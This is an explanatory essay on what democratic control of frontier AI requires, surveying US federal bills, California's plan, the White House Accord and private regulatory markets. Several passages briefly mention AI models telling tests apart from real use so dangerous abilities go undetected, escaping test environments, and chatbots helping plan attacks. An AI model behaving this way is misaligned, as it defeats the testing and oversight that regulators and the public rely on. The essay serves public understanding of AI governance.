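# What democratic control of advanced AI requires: legal authority, speed, coalitions and monitoring

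## What democratic control of AI means and the four conditions it depends on

Democratic control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that the public, acting through elected or otherwise authorised bodies, can set limits on AI, make the companies that build it comply, and change the limits or replace the people who apply them. Legislatures and agencies already exercise this kind of control over medicines, aircraft and banks. Democratic control of AI became a pressing issue with the arrival of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train these models and decide largely for themselves what to build, how to test it and when to release it.

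In the United States, a federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. Federal oversight of frontier AI models, by contrast, has depended on the companies' consent, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Under President Biden, the leading developers volunteered to share details of their models with a new government testing division, and in September 2026 President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Other countries had gone only a little further by early 2026. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that twelve companies published or updated plans for managing frontier risks during 2025. It also found that most risk management was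 still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of it a legal requirement.

Some executives at AI developers think there may be little time to set limits. They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems in a repeating loop. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of that process if nothing constrains it (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

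Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, take the most demanding view of how much the public should decide. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. They object that public debate has dealt only with guardrails, meaning rules that reduce the harm of a technology already on its way, and has skipped the question of whether to build AGI at all. They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can slow or stop a technology when they choose to. The definition above leaves room for that choice. A public that looks at the evidence and leaves developers mostly alone also has control, provided it could decide otherwise next year and enforce that decision.

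### Consultation and state power are different things

Two arrangements can be mistaken for democratic control: a company consulting the public, and a state commanding companies when voters cannot correct the state.

Suppose a developer consults a thousand people on how its chatbot should handle contested political topics, then trains the chatbot on their answers. Those people have influenced the product, but the developer chose the question, could have ignored the answers, and never asked whether it should train the next model. Lazar and Pascal distinguish between giving input and having control, because whoever accepts inputs already controls the agenda and decides where inputs are welcome. They expect the difference to matter most where the public interest conflicts with returns on investment, for instance in how a developer sources and filters its training data. There, they argue, the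 billions already invested will set the agenda whatever the company's legal structure. Their example is OpenAI in November 2023, when a nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days.

One episode is weak evidence for a prediction about every company, but the argument about agendas doesn't depend on that prediction. Even a developer that followed the results of every consultation would still choose what to consult about, and could stop consulting.

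In the 2024 conference paper *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Daniel Bogiatzis-Gibbons adds that consultation can do harm when it looks too much like government. His example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Its bylaws use the word "people" rather than "customers", and it is likened to a "supreme court", yet the public takes very little part in it. He warns that companies or their allies may then call real public oversight redundant.

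His main criticism is that procedures for holding developers to account, and technical standards for their products, leave political choices to experts even though they sound like public control. He borrows the sociologist Ulrich Beck's word "subpolitics" for politics that takes place inside one subsystem of society, such as a profession or a standards committee. When a system flags welfare claims as possible fraud, for example, someone has to decide how many honest claimants it may wrongly accuse, and whether its errors may fall more heavily on one group than on another. If a standards committee decides, it turns a value judgement into a technical specification, and its members answer to no electorate. Under the EU's AI Act, a system certified to such standards is presumed to comply with the law. A committee that writes standards for AI in child protection will not normally ask whether AI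 should be used there at all.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes that citizens hear from experts who disagree with each other, then decide what a system is for and which uses the law permits. They would not need to choose accuracy metrics or training sets, which is his answer to the common objection that the public doesn't know enough to make better decisions. He is more doubtful that the public can control what gets built, because for many kinds of model a builder needs only coding skills, a laptop and an internet connection. That reason doesn't apply to frontier models, which take enormous computing power to train. Few companies have that much, so the public could probably control production at the frontier more easily than it could for AI in general.

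State control of AI can also be mistaken for democratic control. A government might license every developer, inspect every data centre and shut down any model it dislikes, while its citizens have no way to learn what it is doing or to change it. Elections alone may not fix this. Bogiatzis-Gibbons gives the example of a two-party democracy in which both parties allow unlawful surveillance of a minority, so a technically free vote offers no choice on the issue. He therefore argues that a government's own use of AI must be transparent, follow laws that voters can influence through fair elections, and be supervised by an authority independent of the executive. For this independent authority, he draws on the Chinese revolutionary leader Sun Yat-sen, who proposed a separate "control" branch of government with power to audit, censure and impeach officials. Taiwan has a version of it, the Control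 Yuan. Countries that won't rewrite their constitutions could instead create an agency whose board is appointed by the legislature and can't be removed without good cause.

He calls this "weak" control because it covers only the state's own systems, whereas "strong" control also covers private ones. But the requirements matter for regulating developers too, because a regulator with deep access to frontier models could misuse that access.

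### Accountability in three parts

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, Mark Bovens defines accountability narrowly enough to check against facts. He describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

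If the actor is an AI developer and the forum is a public agency, the developer must first tell the agency what it did, why it made those choices and what its tests found. In the debate that follows, the agency can ask for the raw results, question whether the tests were adequate and dispute the developer's reading of them. Finally, the developer may face consequences. Bovens insists that these be possible, because otherwise the developer would only be volunteering information. They might be a fine or an order to withdraw the model, but Bovens also counts informal consequences such as damaging publicity. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot punish anyone, but a parliament can act on what the ombudsman finds.

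Much of what is called accountability does not meet this definition. A developer that publishes a long safety report has informed everybody, but no particular body has the job of questioning the developer. Bovens would call this transparency, which makes accountability easier but is not the same thing. Consultation also falls short, because it collects views before a decision and includes no step at which anyone judges what the actor did.

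Imposing consequences also takes preparation. The book chapter *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability includes "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning inappropriate conduct". For example, a law that allows fines achieves little if the agency has no lawyers to defend them in court.

For frontier AI, the scheme has one large gap, which is that actors explain themselves only after the fact. Bovens notes that the prospect of having to answer also makes people more careful beforehand, and this is true of companies as well. But some harm remains after a mistake is corrected. Bogiatzis-Gibbons recounts that officials in Kentucky withdrew an error-prone automated system for detecting welfare fraud, but the social workers did not regain the skills they had lost, and their routines remained automated. A judgement afterwards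 may do little good when a model helps someone build a weapon, or when anybody can download and copy its files, so control has to include the ability to act before the harm is complete.

### From a chain of events to four conditions

A hypothetical case shows what that ability consists of. An AI developer's internal tests suggest that its newest model can break into hospital computer networks without human help. The developer plans to release the model in three weeks. What would have to be true for the public, rather than the developer alone, to decide what happens next?

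A public body would have to learn of the test results, which requires monitoring infrastructure: the staff, access rights, reporting duties and technical tools it uses to find out what developers and their models do. Honest reporting by the developer is not always enough, because the developer may not know about a dangerous ability either. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so such an ability could go undetected before release.

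Next, the body would have to decide in time. The relevant measure is response time, from the first sign of a problem until a public decision about it takes effect. In the hospital case, anything over three weeks is too long. But acting quickly has risks too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A legislature can ease the dilemma somewhat by deciding in advance what should happen if a test gives a certain result, so that only the finding has to be made quickly in an emergency.

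The body would also need the power to act on its decision. Binding legal authority is a public body's legal power to demand information, order changes, stop a model and punish disobedience. A voluntary commitment is a developer's public promise that no court or agency can enforce as such. The developer in the example may well delay the release if an official asks, but if it refuses, an official without legal power cannot force it to.

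Finally, suppose the agency orders a delay and the developer complies. The developer can still sue, lobby the legislature to cut the agency's budget, or wait for a friendlier government. To use its power again, the agency needs a durable coalition, which is an alliance of groups, parties or states that can pass a rule and defend it afterwards.

Democratic control therefore depends on four conditions: monitoring infrastructure, response time short enough to matter, binding legal authority and a durable coalition. These conditions affect each other, so a real failure will often involve more than one. Legal power to demand documents improves monitoring, for example, and a visible accident can quickly create a coalition. Still, strength in one condition doesn't make up for the absence of another. An agency has no control if it has full information but no power to issue orders, or if it has sweeping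 powers but first learns of each model from news reports.

The four conditions also do not guarantee good policy. A public body could meet them all and still make a foolish decision, which the public would then have to correct.

Legitimacy is not one of the four conditions because it is part of the definition of democratic control. The conditions determine whether control works, regardless of who holds it. A security ministry that answers to no electorate could have excellent monitoring, unlimited legal power and the lasting support of the ruling party, and be able to act within hours. It would meet all four conditions, but its control would not be democratic because the public could change neither its rules nor its leaders.

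This list of conditions is provisional. Bogiatzis-Gibbons's three requirements divide the subject differently and give much more weight to independence from the executive. The Democracy Levels framework grades institutions by how far decisions have passed to a democratic process. Lazar and Pascal want a publicly funded AI developer alongside the private ones. They also point out that people have to use the controls they have, which the four conditions mostly take for granted. Drawing on decades of work on automation, they conclude that people who hand over a task and only supervise it tend to fail at the critical moment. They expect that if AGI governed better than officials do, officials would hand it more and more decisions. An agency could then meet all four conditions on paper even though nobody in it exercised any judgement.

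### The main bodies and the main disagreement

Four kinds of organisation often come up in disputes over these conditions. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's *European AI Office* puts the office's staff at more than 125 and lists the power to impose sanctions among the Commission's tools.

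The US federal testing centre is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently. The new name follows a September 2026 order, described by Giella, in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons under voluntary agreements with developers, and it also represents American interests against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome. It is not a regulator. Its independence is in some doubt because two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials had been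 asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that its findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it more money and attention.

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government. They have enacted frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

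METR, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures what frontier models can do and what risks follow. It has no legal powers, and it can access unreleased models only if their developers agree.

People who want the public to have the final say over AI disagree about which of these bodies to rely on. One camp wants binding statutes enforced by public regulators. Another prefers company commitments, private auditors and existing law, and considers new binding rules unnecessary or harmful. A third thinks elected governments and their agencies give the public too limited a voice. It argues for citizens' assemblies, with members chosen by lottery from the population, and for AI development slow enough for these assemblies to keep up.

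## The case for binding statutes and public regulators

Supporters of binding statutes argue from developers' incentives. A developer that releases a model a month early keeps the extra revenue and its lead over rivals. If the model then helps someone attack a power grid, most of the harm falls on people who never dealt with the company. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore accept more risk than the public would, even if its staff are honest and its safety tests are accurate.

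Suppose, for illustration, that a month's delay in releasing a model would cost its developer $200 million and avoid harm with an expected cost of $1 billion. The delay is worth it for society as a whole. But if the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the delay saves it $100 million and costs it $200 million, so it releases the model. An earlier promise to delay changes neither figure, and breaking it would only add some embarrassment. A fine of more than $100 million would make delay the better choice for the developer, provided it was sure to pay the fine. If regulators catch only half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $200 million.

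Competition makes the promise harder to keep. A developer that delays on its own loses customers to a rival that doesn't, and the public may be no safer, because the rival's model is on sale anyway. A statute applies to all developers, so a cautious one gives up much less by obeying it. That may be part of why some companies ask for rules. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) was glad that the biggest developers were "clamoring for regulation", and argued that a law should require independent monitors at every company. He pointed to social media, where he thought Congress had failed by leaving technology companies to regulate themselves.

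Supporters of binding rules think the voluntary approach has had a fair trial and has fallen short. Karen Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) traces the industry's promises to police itself from a 2024 summit in Seoul to the "morally binding" White House accord of September 2026, then lists problems that emerged despite them. In November, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that four chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, had helped investigators posing as attackers plan a bombing and a strike on the electricity grid. The plans were workable, and each took less than 12 hours. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and more than a dozen other organisations made a similar case to Senate leaders, writing in a letter that voluntary commitments to transparency reach "only as far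 as tech companies will allow".

These failures show that companies sold models with safeguards that outsiders could defeat within a day, while no US regulator was responsible for deciding whether those safeguards were good enough. They don't show that pressure from rivals was the cause, and a company that doesn't know how to make a chatbot refuse reliably won't learn how just because it faces a fine.

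The size of the penalty matters too. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal testing of the most powerful systems, with fines of at least $1 million for each day of noncompliance, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A year of noncompliance at the minimum rate would cost $365 million, about 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion valuation that Kornbluh gives for Anthropic. A developer might well decide to pay, which is a good reason to let a regulator stop a model as well as fine its developer, as most of the newer proposals do.

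### Regulatory debt

The federal government already has some power to suspend access to an AI model, and used it in June 2026. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department invoked export controls, which restrict what may leave the country, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

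Ramzanali and Lenhart object to governing AI through laws written for other purposes and other industries instead of passing laws that suit the technology. Doing so builds up "regulatory debt", by analogy with the "technical debt" programmers incur when shortcuts in old code make each new feature harder to build. Export controls, for example, can take a model off the market, but they give its developer no safety standard to meet and no procedure for showing that it has met one. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom the article cites, call such improvisation "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules.

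For the same reason, Ramzanali and Lenhart want a much broader law than most of their allies do. Developers train models on data from the web and from data brokers, run them on rented cloud computers, and reach users through search engines and app stores. Congress never regulated the problems in those markets, so they argue that a law covering only a few frontier developers may be necessary today but would be "wholly incomplete". They propose a new expert agency responsible for safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

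In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed and a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. They say a similar body for AI could be added once a statute and a public regulator are in place, but couldn't replace them.

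### Duties and the burden of proof

Kornbluh would write specific duties into the statute instead of giving an agency a general instruction to keep AI safe. Some of the duties she suggests come from existing bills. The largest developers might have to keep a working off switch, report safety incidents, check who their customers are (as banks do) and test dangerous models in sealed environments (as laboratories do with deadly pathogens). A developer would also have to prove that its model meets safety standards, much as drug companies must for new drugs, and independent testers would verify the evidence.

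The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. In the earlier example, a developer's tests suggest that its model might be able to break into hospital networks. If the regulator must prove that the model is dangerous, the developer can release it while the evidence is still unclear, and the regulator has to make its case about a model that the developer knows far better. Requiring the developer to prove safety instead would delay release until the doubt is resolved, which gives the developer a reason to run better tests quickly. Some harmless models will also be delayed under this rule.

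Kornbluh suggests that the agency could share enforcement with citizens and states. Citizens could sue, as American environmental laws allow, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal requirements, as they can for children's online privacy. A violation could count as evidence of negligence when an injured person sues. The agency would have deadlines of its own, and default rules would take effect if it missed them.

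The SAFE AI Act is the fullest attempt so far to turn ideas like these into federal legislation. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of it on 19 November 2026. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Violations would carry civil penalties, and the government would have emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". According to Kornbluh, government-assigned testers would check models before release or broad internal use, and developers would be liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries. Internal use is worth covering because a model can escape its test environment, or do its developer's research,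 before any customer has seen it.

The sponsors released a discussion draft of the bill on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of three serious federal bills. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

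The draft also directly addresses recursive self-improvement. The federal testing centre, CAISSI, could make a developer limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the inputs used to develop them, and could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. They also criticise the bill's timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

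The two rival bills rely on independent verification organisations for testing. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers could therefore find it harder to predict what would get a model blocked.

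### Hazard levels and resident examiners

A developer can prove that its model is safe enough only if there is an agreed measure of danger. Senator Mark Kelly's plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), begins with that measure. NIST (the federal standards institute), the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

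Kelly's precedents are the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels. Under the biosafety levels, laboratories that handle deadlier pathogens need stricter containment. On a comparable scale for AI, the developer of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen might have to protect the model's files against theft by a foreign intelligence service, while a weaker model might need only ordinary commercial security.

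Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the leading developers, with full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during development. The framework compares this with the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in contractors' factories to check how weapons are made before one misfires. The examiners would deal strictly with national security and have no say over content moderation or business decisions. That limit should reassure people who fear that inspectors would police speech, but it doesn't address the problems of competition and surveillance that concern Ramzanali and Lenhart.

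Kelly would also require documented risk assessments and independent testing before AI is deployed in high-risk military and intelligence missions. Companies that knowingly conceal serious risks could face civil liability for the resulting harm. But the framework does not specify any power to block or shut down a model, so it is unclear what would happen if a developer disagreed with its examiners.

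### California's plan

California may legislate before Congress does. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. According to his order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in the state, so a Californian statute would reach much of the industry. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Its expert advisers included Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies how to design legal and regulatory systems for AI.

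According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. Third parties would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment. Kornbluh reads the plan as having state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest developers. Newsom had already signed two laws that prepare for this. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

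Developers would also need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Such an order would achieve little if nobody had checked that the protocol worked. The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, and developers would have to disclose more about how far they have automated their research.

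These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports.

### Who should hold the power

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wants a single new federal body to regulate AI. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), he offers sixteen design notes that he calls "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative". He suggests five members, because a group deliberates more than a single head and brings in more perspectives. The commission could investigate, demand regular reports from AI companies, make rules and impose civil penalties, and the courts could review its rules and penalties. Sunstein might require it to weigh costs and benefits when making rules. He would also give it explicit authority to issue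 emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, rather than rely on the existing exception that lets agencies skip the usual rulemaking steps for good cause. He leaves open whether the commission should license AI or be funded by the companies it regulates.

Other proposals give the work to existing departments. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills all put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which already houses CAISSI. Kornbluh distrusts that choice because, she writes, Commerce failed to act for a year on a case of suspected chip smuggling to China. A proposed California ballot measure,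 which the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January, would have created an independent commission to regulate frontier developers.

Several agencies can reasonably share the work of setting standards, since knowledge of pathogens, cyberattacks and nuclear weapons is divided among them. But a shutdown order may come too late if three departments each have to agree, or if each assumes that another will act. Kelly's spread of agencies therefore suits setting standards better than ordering shutdowns.

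Sunstein would like his commission to be independent of the president but doubts that Congress can now make it so, because the Supreme Court has recently turned against independent agencies, except the Federal Reserve. As a fallback, he suggests that the president publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause, though he concedes that nobody could enforce this. A voluntary commitment is a little odd in a design for binding law, and the president could break it as soon as it became inconvenient.

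Kornbluh draws a different lesson from the same rulings. If presidents can dismiss most regulators at will and judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of the law, a vague statute gives the public little protection. She therefore argues that Congress should decide more of the substance itself. She still wants an expert agency with its own funding, but with mandatory duties that make it harder for a hostile administration to do nothing.

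Recursive self-improvement illustrates the drawbacks of both writing a rule into statute and leaving it to a regulator. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose to ban it by statute. No agency could negotiate away such a ban, but Congress would have to define when AI help with research becomes AI designing its own successor, and AI already does a growing share of that research. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISSI set that threshold and revise it as evidence comes in, but an unwilling CAISSI could set it too loosely to constrain any developer. How much detail to put in the statute therefore depends partly on whether one expects the regulator to be sympathetic, and a law has to work under both sympathetic and unsympathetic administrations.

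### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

People who agree on most other things disagree about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more of developers, or a ceiling, which forbids them to. A ceiling is attractive because developers offer much the same model in every state, and one rulebook is easier to follow than fifty. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September 2026 Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, but their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

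An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, combined federal rules with a three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it preempted so much state law.

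By December, support had grown for treating federal standards as a floor, which states may exceed. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", ARI and its allies had asked the Senate for the same, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would preempt stronger state laws. A floor makes particular sense while federal standards are new and untested, because a state can still act if Congress sets them badly or an administration declines to enforce them.

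Emergency shutdown is the hard case for this position. If California orders a developer to switch off a model, users in Ohio may lose it too, though only Californians can vote out the officials who gave the order. One answer is that a model dangerous enough to justify the order threatens Ohio as well. Another is that Congress could require the state to notify a federal agency, which would confirm or lift the order within days.

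### Expertise and capture

The main objection to all of these designs is that public regulators know less about frontier models than the companies do and will end up serving those companies. The knowledge gap is hard to deny. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, and California's current law relies on them to design their own risk management. Kornbluh puts CAISSI's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs.

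Legislatures set those budgets and could change them. The proposals also reduce how much a regulator has to know by itself. Kelly would borrow staff and knowledge from the national laboratories, and resident examiners would learn by watching developers work. A regulator without the burden of proof only has to judge evidence, which is easier than producing it.

The worry that nobody, including the companies, has the necessary expertise yet is harder to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in a federal blueprint published by OpenAI, such as evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. This criticism also applies to the designs above. A drug company can meet its burden of proof because regulators and scientists agree on how to run a clinical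 trial. Without comparable tests for AI, a burden of proof will either block every model or become a formality.

Kelly would build the hazard scale first, though six months is a short time to develop the science needed to measure hazards. Hawley and Blumenthal would start with a federal testing programme to give Congress data for later rules, the stated purpose of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Both approaches are sensible, but emergency powers would still be needed in the meantime, which may be the best defence of the SAFE AI Act's uneven timetable.

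Kornbluh concedes that reliance on expert agencies to interpret vague laws was "already suffering from industry capture" before the recent court rulings. She proposes specific duties, separate funding and enforcers outside the agency, so that a citizen or an attorney general can go to court when the regulator won't. Outside enforcement should work well when a violation is visible, as when a developer fails to publish a required report. It will work less well for a skipped safety test that only the developer's staff and the examiners know about.

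Companies can also shape a law before any regulator exists. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it even harder to legally stop a dangerous release. The detailed statutes Kornbluh prefers give industry lobbyists more clauses to influence during drafting. Making federal law a floor that states can exceed limits the damage somewhat, because a company that won a weak law in Congress would still face stronger ones in California and elsewhere.

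## The case for company commitments, private auditors and existing law

Opponents of new binding law also worry that public regulators know too little, but they see this as a reason not to write detailed statutes yet. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier takes the dangers of frontier models seriously, including bioweapons and models that escape their test environments. He argues, in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), that government as it stands is poorly suited to detecting these dangers or judging whether developers' safeguards are adequate. On this view, developers or specialists close to them should do most of the checking, because developers built the models and hold the test results.

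Rules written early can also lock in the wrong requirements. A law might have required safety tests only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers then learned to make models more capable by letting them compute for longer before answering, so such a law could miss a dangerous model. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives another example. Lawmakers often call for AI systems to be transparent to the people who oversee them, but some early evidence suggests that people trust a faulty recommendation more when someone has explained the model to them. A duty to explain could therefore make human oversight worse. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally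 binding' safety commitments*).

Branch (2025), testifying to a House committee for the consumer group Public Citizen, drew the opposite lesson from railroads, pharmaceuticals and social media. He argued that a lack of early guardrails multiplies harms and erodes public trust. Both sides could be right, because they have different parts of a law in mind. A required testing method may be out of date within a year, but the power to see test results or stop a release doesn't depend on the method used. The argument about timing is therefore strong against detailed technical standards and much weaker against emergency powers.

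Opponents of new law also argue that a statute slows only the developers it covers, not their rivals abroad. They add that AI companies are already subject to the laws on fraud, negligence, computer crime and consumer protection, which courts and agencies know how to apply.

People who accept these arguments disagree about what to rely on. Some prefer commitments that the president obtains from developers, some want private auditors or regulators licensed by the state, and others would rely mainly on general law.

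### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published a one-page pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

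The first layer is a set of controls that track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. An internal team monitors the model and needs enough authority to keep it from hacking into other systems. Outside auditors then evaluate the company's work, and an independent committee of its board reviews progress reports on the controls.

The accord has no penalty for a company that ignores it. Duball notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It does mention possible future "laws or regulations", but the people involved read that differently. According to Basu, Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the pact "a start".

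The commitments had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable it had agreed with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

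Speed is the accord's main advantage. If the companies keep to the timetable, each will have an outside auditor about three months after signing. Congress has not passed the SAFE AI Act, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The parties can also revise the accord at a meeting when they discover that a control doesn't work. Even without a penalty clause, the government could put pressure on a company that openly abandoned the accord, because AI companies want federal contracts and permission to sell abroad. Officials could also use export controls again, as they did against Anthropic in June.

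But the accord leaves most of the important choices to the companies. Each company sets its own minimum standards, hires its own auditor and reviews compliance through its own board. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had met a standard that was far too low. In Bovens's terms, the forum that questions the company and passes judgement on it is the company's own board.

Voters have very little control over these terms. They can elect a different president in 2028, but the new president would inherit a pact that no company has to keep. The terms of an earlier voluntary arrangement changed without any legislator having to vote. In June 2026 Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had said 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump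 signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Three months later, in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group ARI and its allies were still asking the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, which voters would need to read to have much chance of demanding better terms.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark want to use private expertise and let elected governments set the goals. When they wrote, Clark worked at Anthropic and Hadfield listed OpenAI among her affiliations, but they are as critical of industry standards as of slow regulators. Like Bogiatzis-Gibbons, they object that standards committees decide contested questions, such as what counts as bias. They add that most members of the committees that write international AI standards are industry employees. The public also has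 to pay to read these standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that one international standards body had produced by the summer of 2022.

They propose a market in which private regulators compete for customers under public supervision. It would work as follows.

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It can also set a principle, such as keeping the public confident in road safety.
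2. Private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, apply for licences. Each has to show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires every company in the field to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulator can then write rules for its clients, inspect them, order changes and collect fines.
4. Companies choose among the regulators and may switch, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They aren't supposed to compete on leniency, because all of them have to meet the government's outcome.
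5. The government checks the results and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator that falls short.

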